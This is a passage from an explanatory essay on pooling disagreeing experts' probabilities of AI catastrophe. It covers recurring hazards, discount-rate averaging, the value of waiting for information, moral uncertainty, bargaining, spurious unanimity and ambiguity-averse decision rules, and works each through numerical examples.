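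Now compare two policies. One halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from whichever urn the person gets, and the other halves the chance of getting the worse urn. They reduce the risk by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Dangerous balls in the two urns | Halve the odds within the urn | Halve the chance of the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 4.5 | 4.5 |
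| 99.1% (one time in ten) or 0.1% | 0.13 | 4.95 |

When nearly all the balls in one urn are dangerous, making the draw slightly safer barely reduces the risk, while changing the urn reduces it a lot. The split between urns therefore matters only if the analyst knows whether the policy can change the urn or the draw.

In reply to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Rheingans-Yoo argued that even if most worlds are safe and the rest are nearly hopeless, safety work can still be valuable if people can influence which kind of world we are in. Suppose three quarters of experts say that safe AI is almost certainly much harder to build than unsafe AI, and a quarter say that it almost certainly isn't. They might disagree about a fixed technical fact. But the answer might also depend on who builds the technology, if well-funded developers can easily add a safety team and others can't. A policy could then change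 the odds by limiting who can build it. The survey answers alone don't show which of these the experts had in mind.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* has a related difficulty. It describes a thought experiment in which many copies of today's civilisation run from slightly different starting conditions, and considers using the share of surviving copies that flourish as a guide to how much good deliberate work could do. The essay acknowledges that this is contentious. If half the surviving copies flourish, the outcome depends on something that differs between them, but policy may not be able to change it.

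### Hazards that recur every year

A *hazard* is the probability of catastrophe in one year, given survival until then. In Toby Ord's example, an institution might fail in any year. One expert puts the hazard at 10% and another at 0.1%. The value of a decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts.

If the experts are equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean of 5.05% is the right probability of failure in the first year. But a constant annual hazard of h gives an expected lifetime of 1/h years. The institution's expected lifetime is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is. The average is 505 years, equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.198%. Averaging the hazards first gives 19.8 years, and using the log-odds average of 1.04% gives 96.

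The same thing happens with the chance of surviving for a given number of years:

| Years | Average of the experts' survival probabilities | Survival at the average hazard | Single hazard that gives the correct average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.95% | 94.95% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 48% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 41% | 0.003% | 0.45% |

A participant in the online debate over pooling explained that using 5.05% every year treats the years as independent, but each year without a failure is evidence for the lower estimate. After ten safe years, the weight on the expert who said 10% falls from 50% to 26%, and the probability of failure in the next year is 2.7%. After 50 safe years, that probability is about 0.15%.

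That explanation depends on the hazard staying the same. AI systems are becoming more capable, and safe years with weak systems may provide little evidence about strong ones. If two experts agree about present systems and disagree only about future ones, survival until those systems arrive gives no reason to favour either expert.

The general rule is to work out the quantity the decision depends on for each expert, average the results, and convert back to a probability only if a model needs one. If the value of a decision at probability p is f(p), then:

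pooled p = f⁻¹(w₁f(p₁) + w₂f(p₂) + … + wₙf(pₙ))

Mathematicians call this an f-mean. For a one-off loss, f(p) is proportional to p, and the rule gives the arithmetic mean. For an expected lifetime, f(p) is 1/p, and the rule gives the harmonic mean, which is 0.198% in Ord's example. The rule gives the log-odds average only if every doubling of the odds changes the value by the same amount, and few policies have benefits like that. Like the mixture argument, the rule depends on treating the experts' estimates as rival hypotheses.

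The same pair of estimates can therefore need two different averages, depending on the question. In another of Ord's examples, two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing each night, and the other gives it one in ten trillion. Giving the estimates equal weight makes the risk tonight 25%, almost all of it from the first estimate, so nobody should sleep there. Yet the expected time until the flat collapses is about five trillion nights, because the second estimate dominates that average. One reader objected that both estimates are absurd for a real flat, which is a good reason not to give them equal weight.

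Published estimates of extinction risk differ enough for this to matter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit model of research funding, uses annual extinction hazards of 0.00016% from superforecasters and 0.00385% from domain experts, a 24-fold difference. If those hazards stayed constant, humanity could expect to last 625,000 years at the first and 26,000 at the second, an average of about 325,000. The average hazard, 0.0020%, gives only about 50,000 years, so an analyst who values the whole human future and uses that hazard would understate its expected length by a factor of 6.5.

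Recurring hazards also change how much there is to lose. Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Ord's institution shows how this can happen. Lowering its hazard by 0.1 percentage points for one year adds a full year to its expected lifetime if the annual hazard is 0.1%, but only about four days if it is 10%, because the institution is then expected to last only a hundredth as long afterwards. If a policy instead removes a fixed share of one year's hazard, this difference is cancelled out, because there is a hundred times more risk to remove at 10% than at 0.1%. Removing the whole hazard for one year, for example, adds exactly one year whichever expert is right. The benefit of such a policy therefore doesn't depend on the pooled probability.

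Some proposals for regulating AI now set limits on hazards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposed cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. To get a probability from such figures, Gan adds up the hazards over the period and applies the formula:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the total. A year at 1% a month gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.386. Suppose one expert gives 75% for a stated period and another gives 5%. The average of the two probabilities is 40%, but averaging the two values of H and converting back gives 51%. For a single loss during that period, the right figure is 40%, because the expected loss depends on the probability and not on H.

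### What economists learned from discount rates

Economists have debated this same question about discount rates. At a constant rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, a number called the discount factor. A hazard shrinks the expected value of future benefits in the same way, since the beneficiaries may not survive.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when nobody knows the future rate, an analyst should average the discount factors and not the rates. The effective rate then falls as the horizon gets longer. The reason is the one that made the sceptical expert dominate the institution's lifetime: at a high rate, a distant dollar is worth almost nothing, so nearly all the average comes from the lowest rate. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, give two examples in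 which the average rate is 4%:

| Equally likely rates | 1 year | 30 years | 100 years | 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% or 5% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% or 7% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

An analyst who follows the rule to average whatever the decision depends on must still work out what that is. For example, a project might cost $1 now and pay $50 in a century, with interest rates of 1% and 7% equally likely. The average present value of the payment is about $9.20, so the project passes. But the analyst could instead compare the $50 with what the dollar would have grown to if invested elsewhere. That is $2.72 at 1% and $1,097 at 7%, an average of $550, so the project fails badly. The results differ because the two calculations value the money at different dates, though they use the same rates and weights.

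Freeman (2010) argued for averaging present values. He proved that averaging future values can lead a planner to reject projects that would raise expected utility, because people want to smooth their consumption over time. A dollar is worth less to them in a future where high returns have made everyone rich. But Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, showed that no social preference within the standard framework, discounted expected utility, supports Weitzman's method in general. Neither average of dollars is sure to track utility, which is what ultimately matters.

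The source of the disagreement matters too. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate to use for projects to counter climate change. Their answers ran from −3% to 27%. When he averaged the discount factors, the effective rate fell with time. Freeman and Groom calculate that it drops from 4% for next year to 1.27% over 400 years.

They point out that the question was ambiguous. Some economists may have given an ethical judgement about how much future people should count, and others a forecast of interest rates. Ethical disagreement doesn't shrink when more people answer, so Weitzman's steep decline may be defensible, though Freeman and Groom say there is no uncontroversial way to combine ethical views. Forecasting errors partly cancel. If n forecasts have independent errors with variance σ² and their average is r̄, the rate for a horizon of H years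 (H is now a number of years) is about:

R(H) = r̄ − σ²H / (2n)

With a large n, the rate hardly declines. Economists read the same papers, so their errors aren't independent. But even if all 2,160 answers held only as much information as 12 independent ones, the rate for 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Using Weitzman's method triples the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more ton of emissions), from about $5 to $16 per ton of carbon in Freeman and Groom's calculation.

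The four-expert panel raised the question of whether a spread of estimates reflects error that averaging can cancel or uncertainty that will remain. The same question applies to hazards. The institution's 48% chance of lasting 50 years assumes that annual hazards of 10% and 0.1% are both possible. If they were noisy measurements of the same hazard, and pooling narrowed it to 1.04%, the chance would be 59%.

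Better survey questions can settle part of this. *Discounting Disentangled*, a later survey, asked experts about each component of the discount rate separately, including how much less they would count welfare just because it is in the future. The experts still disagreed about methods and values, but more than three quarters found a 2% rate acceptable. Surveys on AI risk could likewise ask separately about the size of a hazard, how it will change over time, and how a policy would affect it.

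### When waiting brings information

The spread of estimates also matters when a decision can wait. Suppose a government can start a $150 billion programme now or in five years. The programme removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, so it breaks even at a probability of 1.5%. Starting late forfeits a tenth of the benefit, because the catastrophe may come first. Both experts on Panel A say 2%, while the two on Panel B say 0.1% and 3.9%. Within the five years, research will show which Panel B expert is right.

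| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 2% | 2% |
| Start now | +$50 billion | +$50 billion |
| Wait, then decide | +$30 billion | +$100.5 billion |

With panel A, there is nothing to learn, and waiting costs $20 billion. With panel B, the government will start the programme only if the risk turns out to be 3.9%, in which case it gains $351 billion − $150 billion = $201 billion. If the risk turns out to be 0.1%, it spends nothing. The average gain from waiting is $100.5 billion, which is $50.5 billion more than from starting now, although both panels have the same mean probability.

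A government that used panel B's log-odds average of 0.63% would also decline to start now. But it would decline because it thought the programme was a bad one, and it would have no reason to pay for the research or revisit the decision.

A spread between the experts' probabilities is useful only if learning more could change the government's choice. If the two experts said 1.8% and 2.2%, the government would want the programme in either case, and waiting would again be worth only $30 billion. With panel B, waiting is better only if the research has more than a 28% chance of settling the matter. Even if the research were certain to settle it, the government should start now if starting late would lose more than about 36% of the benefit.

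*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a high risk of passing a tipping point favour early action. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on companies deciding whether to adopt AI, draws on the investment literature to argue that firms should generally want more than a positive net benefit before making an irreversible investment. It cautions, however, that waiting counts as an option only if the downside is bounded and there will be a real decision to make later. A government does not have that option if a catastrophe becomes unavoidable while it waits. The paper also considers a pilot, in which a firm spends a limited sum to learn before it commits. For AI risk, that could mean funding research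 into which expert is right. The essay *Understanding how hard alignment is…* recommends this research because the answer would change what humanity should do.

Whether the value of information favours caution depends on which step is hard to undo. In the example so far, it was an argument for delaying safety spending. Suppose instead that the irreversible step is releasing an AI system that would bring $3 trillion in benefits, and the same two panels estimate the chance that it causes a $100 trillion catastrophe. Both panels have a mean estimate of 2%, so releasing the system now has an expected net benefit of $1 trillion with either panel. If waiting loses a tenth of the $3 trillion, it lowers the expected net benefit to $0.7 trillion with panel A but raises it to $1.3 trillion with panel B, because the government can cancel the release if the risk turns out to be 3.9%.

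Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this kind of choice and distinguish learning about a technology by scaling it up from learning about it by letting time pass at the same scale. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. But if the government could learn which expert in panel B was right only by releasing the system, it would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth the same $0.7 trillion as with panel A.

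## Disagreement about values and moral uncertainty

The calculations so far have put the same value on the loss whichever expert is right. But people also disagree about how bad an outcome would be, and averaging their probabilities cannot settle that. Sometimes this disagreement has already affected the probabilities, because some survey questions let respondents decide what counts as a catastrophe.

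### What counts as a catastrophe

Suppose two AI researchers both put 5% on AI killing everyone, 30% on benign AI systems permanently running the world while people lead long and comfortable lives, and 65% on people staying in charge. They answer the 2023 survey's question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One thinks losing control of the future is a severe disempowerment however pleasant life is, and answers 35%. The other thinks nothing important would be lost if benign AI systems ran the world, and answers 5%. The mean is 20% and the log-odds average is 14%, but neither is a better estimate than the other, because the researchers don't disagree about what will happen. We can't tell from the survey's answers alone how often this occurred.

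In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this problem by defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's term "existential catastrophe" means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so anyone estimating its probability has to decide what that potential consists of. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. An analyst needs the 0.1% figure if they care only about permanent loss, and something close to 5% if they care about the deaths.

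Counting deaths also has a drawback, because a comfortable future under AI rule would never count as a catastrophe, even for a government whose citizens would hate it. It would be better to ask experts for the probability of each outcome, described in neutral terms, and let the decision-maker judge how good or bad each one is.

### Adding up over ethical views

Shulman and Thornley give two main reasons why a catastrophe would be bad. It could kill billions of people, and it could prevent an enormous number of future people from living. Many people reject the second reason, and a government may be unsure whether to accept it. This is an example of *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which ethical view is right and therefore about how bad an outcome is.

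MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle it in the same way as uncertainty about facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* on an ethical view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is right. The decision-maker multiplies this by their credence in the view and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of A = c₁V₁(A) + c₂V₂(A) + … + cₘVₘ(A)

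Here cⱼ is the credence in view j, and Vⱼ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. This is the mixture argument again, with ethical views in place of experts.

One argument for giving ethical claims probabilities, even if ethical truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, is that the same is true of the thousandth digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it is a 7. Another example is a person who is unsure whether chickens are persons, and who can't tell whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if the decision to eat chicken depended on which it was.

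A simpler rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be right, but its result can depend on how finely the views are divided. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they then learned that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and found them equally plausible, each version would have 30% and they would have to follow the rival, even though both versions still give the same advice.

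To see what adding up does to a pooled probability, suppose a government gives equal weight to two estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, 0.1% and 10%. It has 90% credence that only people alive now matter, which makes the loss 8 billion lives. It has 10% credence that all future people matter equally. If there would be a thousand of them for each person alive today, the loss is about 8 trillion lives. Multiplying the weights, the probability and the loss gives each cell's contribution to the expected loss:

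| | Only present people matter (90%) | All future people matter (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.1% | 3.6 million lives | 400 million lives |
| Probability 10% | 360 million lives | 40 billion lives |

The total is 40.8 billion, and 98% of it comes from the bottom right cell, which has only 5% of the weight. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities (5.05%) with their log-odds average (1.04%) would divide the total by about five. Lowering the credence that future people matter from 10% to 1% would divide it by about nine, and assuming a million future people for each living person would multiply it by nearly a thousand. Either of these last two inputs can change the total more than the choice of average does, and experts on AI have no special authority on them.

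Shulman and Thornley object that arguments from the value of future people justify too much. On the view in the right-hand column, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 8 billion lives in expectation, as many as are alive today, so almost any sacrifice by the present generation would be justified. They think voters would never accept this, and that governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports much more spending for the sake of people alive today. Jones's economic model instead includes an explicit weight on future people.

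### Common scales and high stakes

An analyst can add the table's two columns because both views measure losses in lives. The analyst could instead assume that extinction is equally bad on both views, since on each it is the loss of everyone who matters. The bottom left cell would then supply 89% of the total and the bottom right cell 10%, even though the probabilities and credences are unchanged.

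Other pairs of views are even harder to compare, such as one that forbids certain acts absolutely and one that only ranks outcomes from better to worse. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the lack of a common scale as the main reason for doubting that moral uncertainty works like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that people have intuitions about many such comparisons, and that there is a principled way to put views on one scale even when comparisons between them are meaningless. The rule may therefore be usable in principle, but an analyst must still choose a scale, and the result may depend on that choice.

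The second objection is that views with very high stakes dominate the calculation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this the fanaticism problem. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, as it would be for any credence above zero. Likewise, if a government had any credence in a view on which human extinction is infinitely bad, any policy that lowered the risk of extinction would have infinite value. This would be true whether the government pooled the four-expert panel's estimates to 2.78% or 0.32%.

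In fact the rule wouldn't give that verdict. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong, which makes not lying worth minus infinity too. He also can't rule out views on which either option is infinitely right, and once he counts those, neither option has a defined value. The authors respond that ordinary decision theory faces the same problem, for example with the possibility of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. This is a fair defence of the analogy with factual uncertainty, but they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

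### Bargains and parliaments

Kaczmarek and colleagues would have the decision-maker imagine a negotiation. Each ethical view gets a representative, who controls a share of the money equal to the decision-maker's credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal. For two views, the chosen deal is the option a that maximises the product of their gains, a solution that comes from the mathematician John Nash:

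[V₁(a) − V₁(d)] × [V₂(a) − V₂(d)]

where d is what happens if there is no deal. In one of their examples, one representative would spend half of a fortune on fertility treatment and the other would spend half on contraception, so that the two halves cancel out. Both do better by giving everything to malaria prevention.

This method doesn't need a common scale for different views' values. Multiplying all of one view's values by a thousand multiplies the product by a thousand for every deal, so the best deal stays the same. A view therefore can't determine the result just because its stakes are high.

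Bargaining also makes the pooled probability much less important. Suppose a donor with the same ethical credences as the government has $10 million, which would save 2,000 lives if spent on malaria nets or remove a millionth of the extinction risk if spent on AI safety. At the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, AI safety saves an expected 404 lives if only present people matter and 404,000 if all future people do. Maximising expected choiceworthiness sends all the money to AI safety. Under bargaining, the representatives have nothing to offer each other, so $9 million goes to nets and $1 million to AI safety. The log-odds average gives the same split, as does any probability between 0.025% and 25%, because the two views favour different causes throughout that range. The arithmetic mean is still useful for working out what each view recommends, but it plays no part in combining them.

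A pause in AI development can't be divided between moral views the way a donation can. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the credence we give it. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If delegates simply voted for what their own view recommends, a view with 10% credence would have a 10% chance of deciding the outcome, however high the stakes are according to that view.

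Decisions under moral uncertainty should sometimes account for how much is at stake on each moral view. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, a view with 51% credence calls an option slightly better, while a view with 49% credence calls it gravely wrong, so choosing it would be reckless. Bargaining between representatives of the views can partly account for the stakes if they trade across many decisions, each giving way on what matters less to them. In an early version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively preferred the latter overall.

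### Agreeing on a pause for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a policy isn't always justified by the fact that everyone in a society wants it. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect and hope that the bridge will end their traditional way of life. The others want to keep that way of life, and expect the bridge to leave it intact while adding a little convenience. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, agreement on a policy for conflicting reasons, and says that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

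A vote on pausing AI development could be like this. Suppose a pause would end either in a permanent ban, with people in charge for good, or in a careful handover of power to benign AI. One group wants people to stay in charge and thinks a ban is the likelier result. The other wants the handover and thinks that is likelier. The numbers below come from an example by Elkin and Pettigrew about two people choosing a film, and having no pause is worth 0 to everyone:

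| | Chance of ban | Value of ban | Chance of handover | Value of handover | Expected value of pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want people in charge | 75% | 3 | 25% | −5 | 1 |
| Want benign AI in charge | 25% | −5 | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| Average beliefs and values | 50% | −1 | 50% | −1 | −1 |

Both groups want the pause, but a government that averages their beliefs and values rejects it. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities also gives 50%, so the government still rejects the pause. Adopting one group's values doesn't change the result either, because at 50% the pause is worth −1 to either group. If the government gives each group's values the same weight as that group's beliefs, it accepts the pause only when one group has more than about 85% of the weight.

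The result also depends on how an analyst puts the question. Asking each group only how much it values a pause gives an average of 1, while asking separately about the ban and the handover gives −1. Elkin and Pettigrew report that in some cases the group's preference flips back and forth as the outcomes are described in more detail. A study of how much people would pay for a pause could therefore favour it, while one that collected probabilities and values separately could oppose it, even if everyone answered both honestly.

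Mongin's argument shows that the government can't justify the pause by pointing to the agreement, because at least one group has misjudged where the pause would probably lead and might oppose it if it knew better. The argument doesn't show that the pause is a mistake.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

The earlier theorem about unanimous experts assumed that they value outcomes alike. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, dropped that assumption. They looked for a procedure that meets four conditions:

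- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all the members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

They proved that the only way to meet all four conditions is to use one person's probabilities as the group's, whatever the others think. The arithmetic mean, the median and the log-odds average all fail unless one person gets all the weight.

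The usual response is to weaken the last condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, losing (and dying) is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. Each therefore wants to fight only if he is more than about 83% sure of winning, and they can't both be right. The paper requires society to respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. People disagree about those probabilities for both the duel and the pause, so the weaker condition doesn't apply to either.

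With this weaker condition, they show that society's probabilities must be a linear combination of its members' probabilities, and its values a linear combination of their values. This gives the arithmetic mean new support. The condition applies directly only to choices where people agree on the probabilities, but it also restricts how society can treat the events they disagree about. It doesn't determine the weights, and even ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

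Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that people can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons, as Ana and Ben did when they both gave a 10% chance of catastrophe but disagreed about whether misuse or loss of control would cause it. Dietrich would respect unanimity only when people agree on the probability of everything. If the group must also update by Bayes' rule and respond smoothly to changes in opinion, it has to average values arithmetically but beliefs geometrically, which is log-space pooling. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the two men learn that one of them lacks a superior weapon. Averaging beliefs arithmetically makes the duel worth −0.19 to the group if they update before pooling and about 0.08 if they pool first. Averaging them geometrically makes it worth 0.01 in either order.

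Dietrich therefore agrees with Gilboa and colleagues about averaging values but not about averaging probabilities. Choosing between their methods involves the same tradeoff that people with identical values face, between preserving probabilities that everyone shares and getting the same result whether pooling happens before or after people learn new information.

Even agreement on both beliefs and values can mislead when people have private information, as the two historians did. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, and each sees only their own. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would say that, so an observer who hears both can conclude that the total is two, which is even.

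### Averaging within one valuation

A government consulting experts about AI risk can avoid much of the trouble caused by disagreement about values if it asks them only for probabilities and supplies the values itself. Every expert's estimate is then combined with the same loss, so the expected loss is linear in probability and the arguments for the arithmetic mean apply as strongly as before. Those arguments don't justify averaging over different valuations, because that also requires a common scale and a weight for each view, and neither follows from the linearity of expected loss.

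An analyst can still show how much the result depends on the value assigned to the loss. If the loss is $100 trillion, the $100 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a probability of 1%. If future people make the loss a thousand times larger, the programme breaks even at 0.001%, and even the most sceptical member of the four-expert panel, at 0.01%, should support it. If the loss is only $10 trillion, the programme breaks even at 10%, and its cost exceeds its expected benefit under both the panel's arithmetic mean and its log-odds average. The choice between those two averages changes the result only if the loss is between about $36 trillion and $310 trillion.

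## Deciding without a single pooled probability

The methods described so far all produce a single probability, or at least a single expected value. Some critics object that a single number hides how little the experts know. They would either describe each expert's uncertainty in more detail or change the rule for choosing a policy.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the first approach with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. The *belief* in rolling a star is the share of sides known to have one, which is one in six, or 17%. The *plausibility* is the share that could have one, which is four in six, or 67%, because only two sides are known to be blank. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable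 probability is 33%.

Lohn would describe each expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for it (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. The brief's formula for probability leaves out ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

Two experts can therefore both say 25% and mean very different things. One may have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, so that belief and plausibility are both 25%. The other may have almost no evidence either way, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which gives catastrophe a plausibility of 99.7%.

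The sceptical and worried groups in the adversarial collaboration might agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is still unknown. If both groups had a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, the sceptics would reach 0.1% with an N of 0.4995, and the worried group would reach 25% with an N of 0.0015. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments suggest that their beliefs in catastrophe did differ.

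These distinctions don't settle whether to fund the $100 billion programme that breaks even at a 1% risk. The second expert's belief of 0.1% is below that threshold, but their probability and plausibility are above it. A government making a one-off choice needs only the probability, which is 25% for both experts. If it can wait for research, the ignorance also matters.

### Combining 15% and 20%

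In Lohn's main example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. An analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the 0.85 and 0.80 that the two experts don't assign to catastrophe represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined belief in catastrophe is then the chance that at least one expert's evidence holds, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32.

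If one expert gives catastrophe a weight of 0.15 and another gives it 0.20, and their remaining weights of 0.85 and 0.80 are evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which raises the belief to 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042.

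An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable can multiply their evidence by 0.3 and count the other 0.7 as ignorance. The last column below applies the brief's formula to each result:

| Meaning of the remainder | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yager or Dempster | 0.32 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | 4.2% |
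| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 | 15.7% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 | 15.7% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Log-space pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 | 17.4% |

Under this formula, an expert with no evidence against catastrophe can't have meant 15% as a probability, because the first row gives 100%. The tenfold range in belief therefore comes partly from reading the same number as two different kinds of statement. Lohn suggests still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. That seems sensible however the analyst pools the answers.

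The 4.2% also implicitly assumes that both experts started from a probability of 50%. If they had started from 5%, the same reports would combine to 46%. Few people would start from 50% for human extinction, so the 4.2% isn't a cautious default.

For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends log-space pooling, partly because it has external Bayesianity. The brief's footnote defines this as getting the same answer whatever order the experts are combined in, but the standard definition is that pooling and then updating gives the same answer as updating and then pooling. The difference matters because plain averaging also gives the same answer in either order in the footnote's example, where experts A and B each combine with C before combining with each other. A and B each get a quarter of the weight, and C gets half.

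Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best, that some give paradoxical results, and that analysts have more practice estimating probabilities. The other advantage the brief claims, that "belief" and "plausibility" are familiar words, is doubtful. In a set of slides, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University reports how people used "likely" for the chance that a substance causes cancer. The lowest probability they would call likely varied by four orders of magnitude, and the ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" overlapped, so everyday words for uncertainty need numbers attached.

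Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number, or even a range, on the risk. Suppose four barriers stand between humanity and catastrophe, and each has a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones fail. The risk is then 6.25%. There may also be barriers that nobody has thought of. Treating them as one more barrier with a 50% chance of failing halves the risk to 3.1%, but if there are four of them, each with that same chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%.

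This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a government still has to decide whether to fund the programme. If it declines because nobody knows the probability, it makes the same choice as someone who is confident that the risk is below 1%. Grossi's example also allows an upper limit. Extra barriers can only lower the risk, so it can't exceed 6.25% if the figures for the four known barriers are right.

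### Judging by the worst credible probability

Other critics keep the experts' probabilities but change the decision rule, usually because of *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for known probabilities. An ambiguity-averse official would rather face a hazard that two experts both put at 2% than one that the first expert puts at 0.1% and the second at 3.9%.

In the strictest version, the decision-maker finds each action's lowest expected value under any probability in a credible set, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, suggests this rule as a possible extension of Jones's model.

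For the four-expert panel (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%), the worst probability is 10%. At that probability, the programme reduces the expected loss from $10 trillion to $9 trillion. It costs $0.1 trillion, so the government should fund it, as it should at any cost below $1 trillion.

Applying the same idea to net benefits gives the opposite answer. At worst, if the most sceptical expert is right, the programme has a net loss of $99 billion, while doing nothing always has a net benefit of zero. Cost-benefit analyses usually report net benefits, so an instruction to "assume the worst" must also specify which quantity it applies to.

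The rule's result also depends entirely on which experts the analyst counts as credible. A fifth expert who said 50% would raise the acceptable cost to $5 trillion, even if the government thought that expert had one chance in a thousand of being right. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the highest answer was 100%, so the analyst has to decide which answers to count.

### Weighting the experts' expected values

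In 2005, the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule. The decision-maker works out an option's expected value under each expert's probability, passes each result through a function φ, and takes the weighted average:

score of option a = w₁φ(V₁(a)) + w₂φ(V₂(a)) + … + wₙφ(Vₙ(a))

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value with the arithmetic mean. If φ bends downwards, bad expected values get extra weight. In a simple version, the analyst raises each expert's expected loss to a power k, averages the results for each option, and picks the option with the lowest average. With k = 1 there is no ambiguity aversion, and as k rises the rule approaches the worst-case rule.

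With k = 2, the panel's expected losses of $0.01, $0.1, $1 and $10 trillion have an average square of 25.3. The programme lowers this to 21.0, so it passes. It already passed at the arithmetic mean, but the rules differ in how much they would let the government spend on removing a tenth of the risk:

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost | Break-even probability at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average | $32 billion | 0.32% |
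| Arithmetic mean | $278 billion | 2.8% |
| Ambiguity-averse, k = 1.5 | $603 billion | 6.0% |
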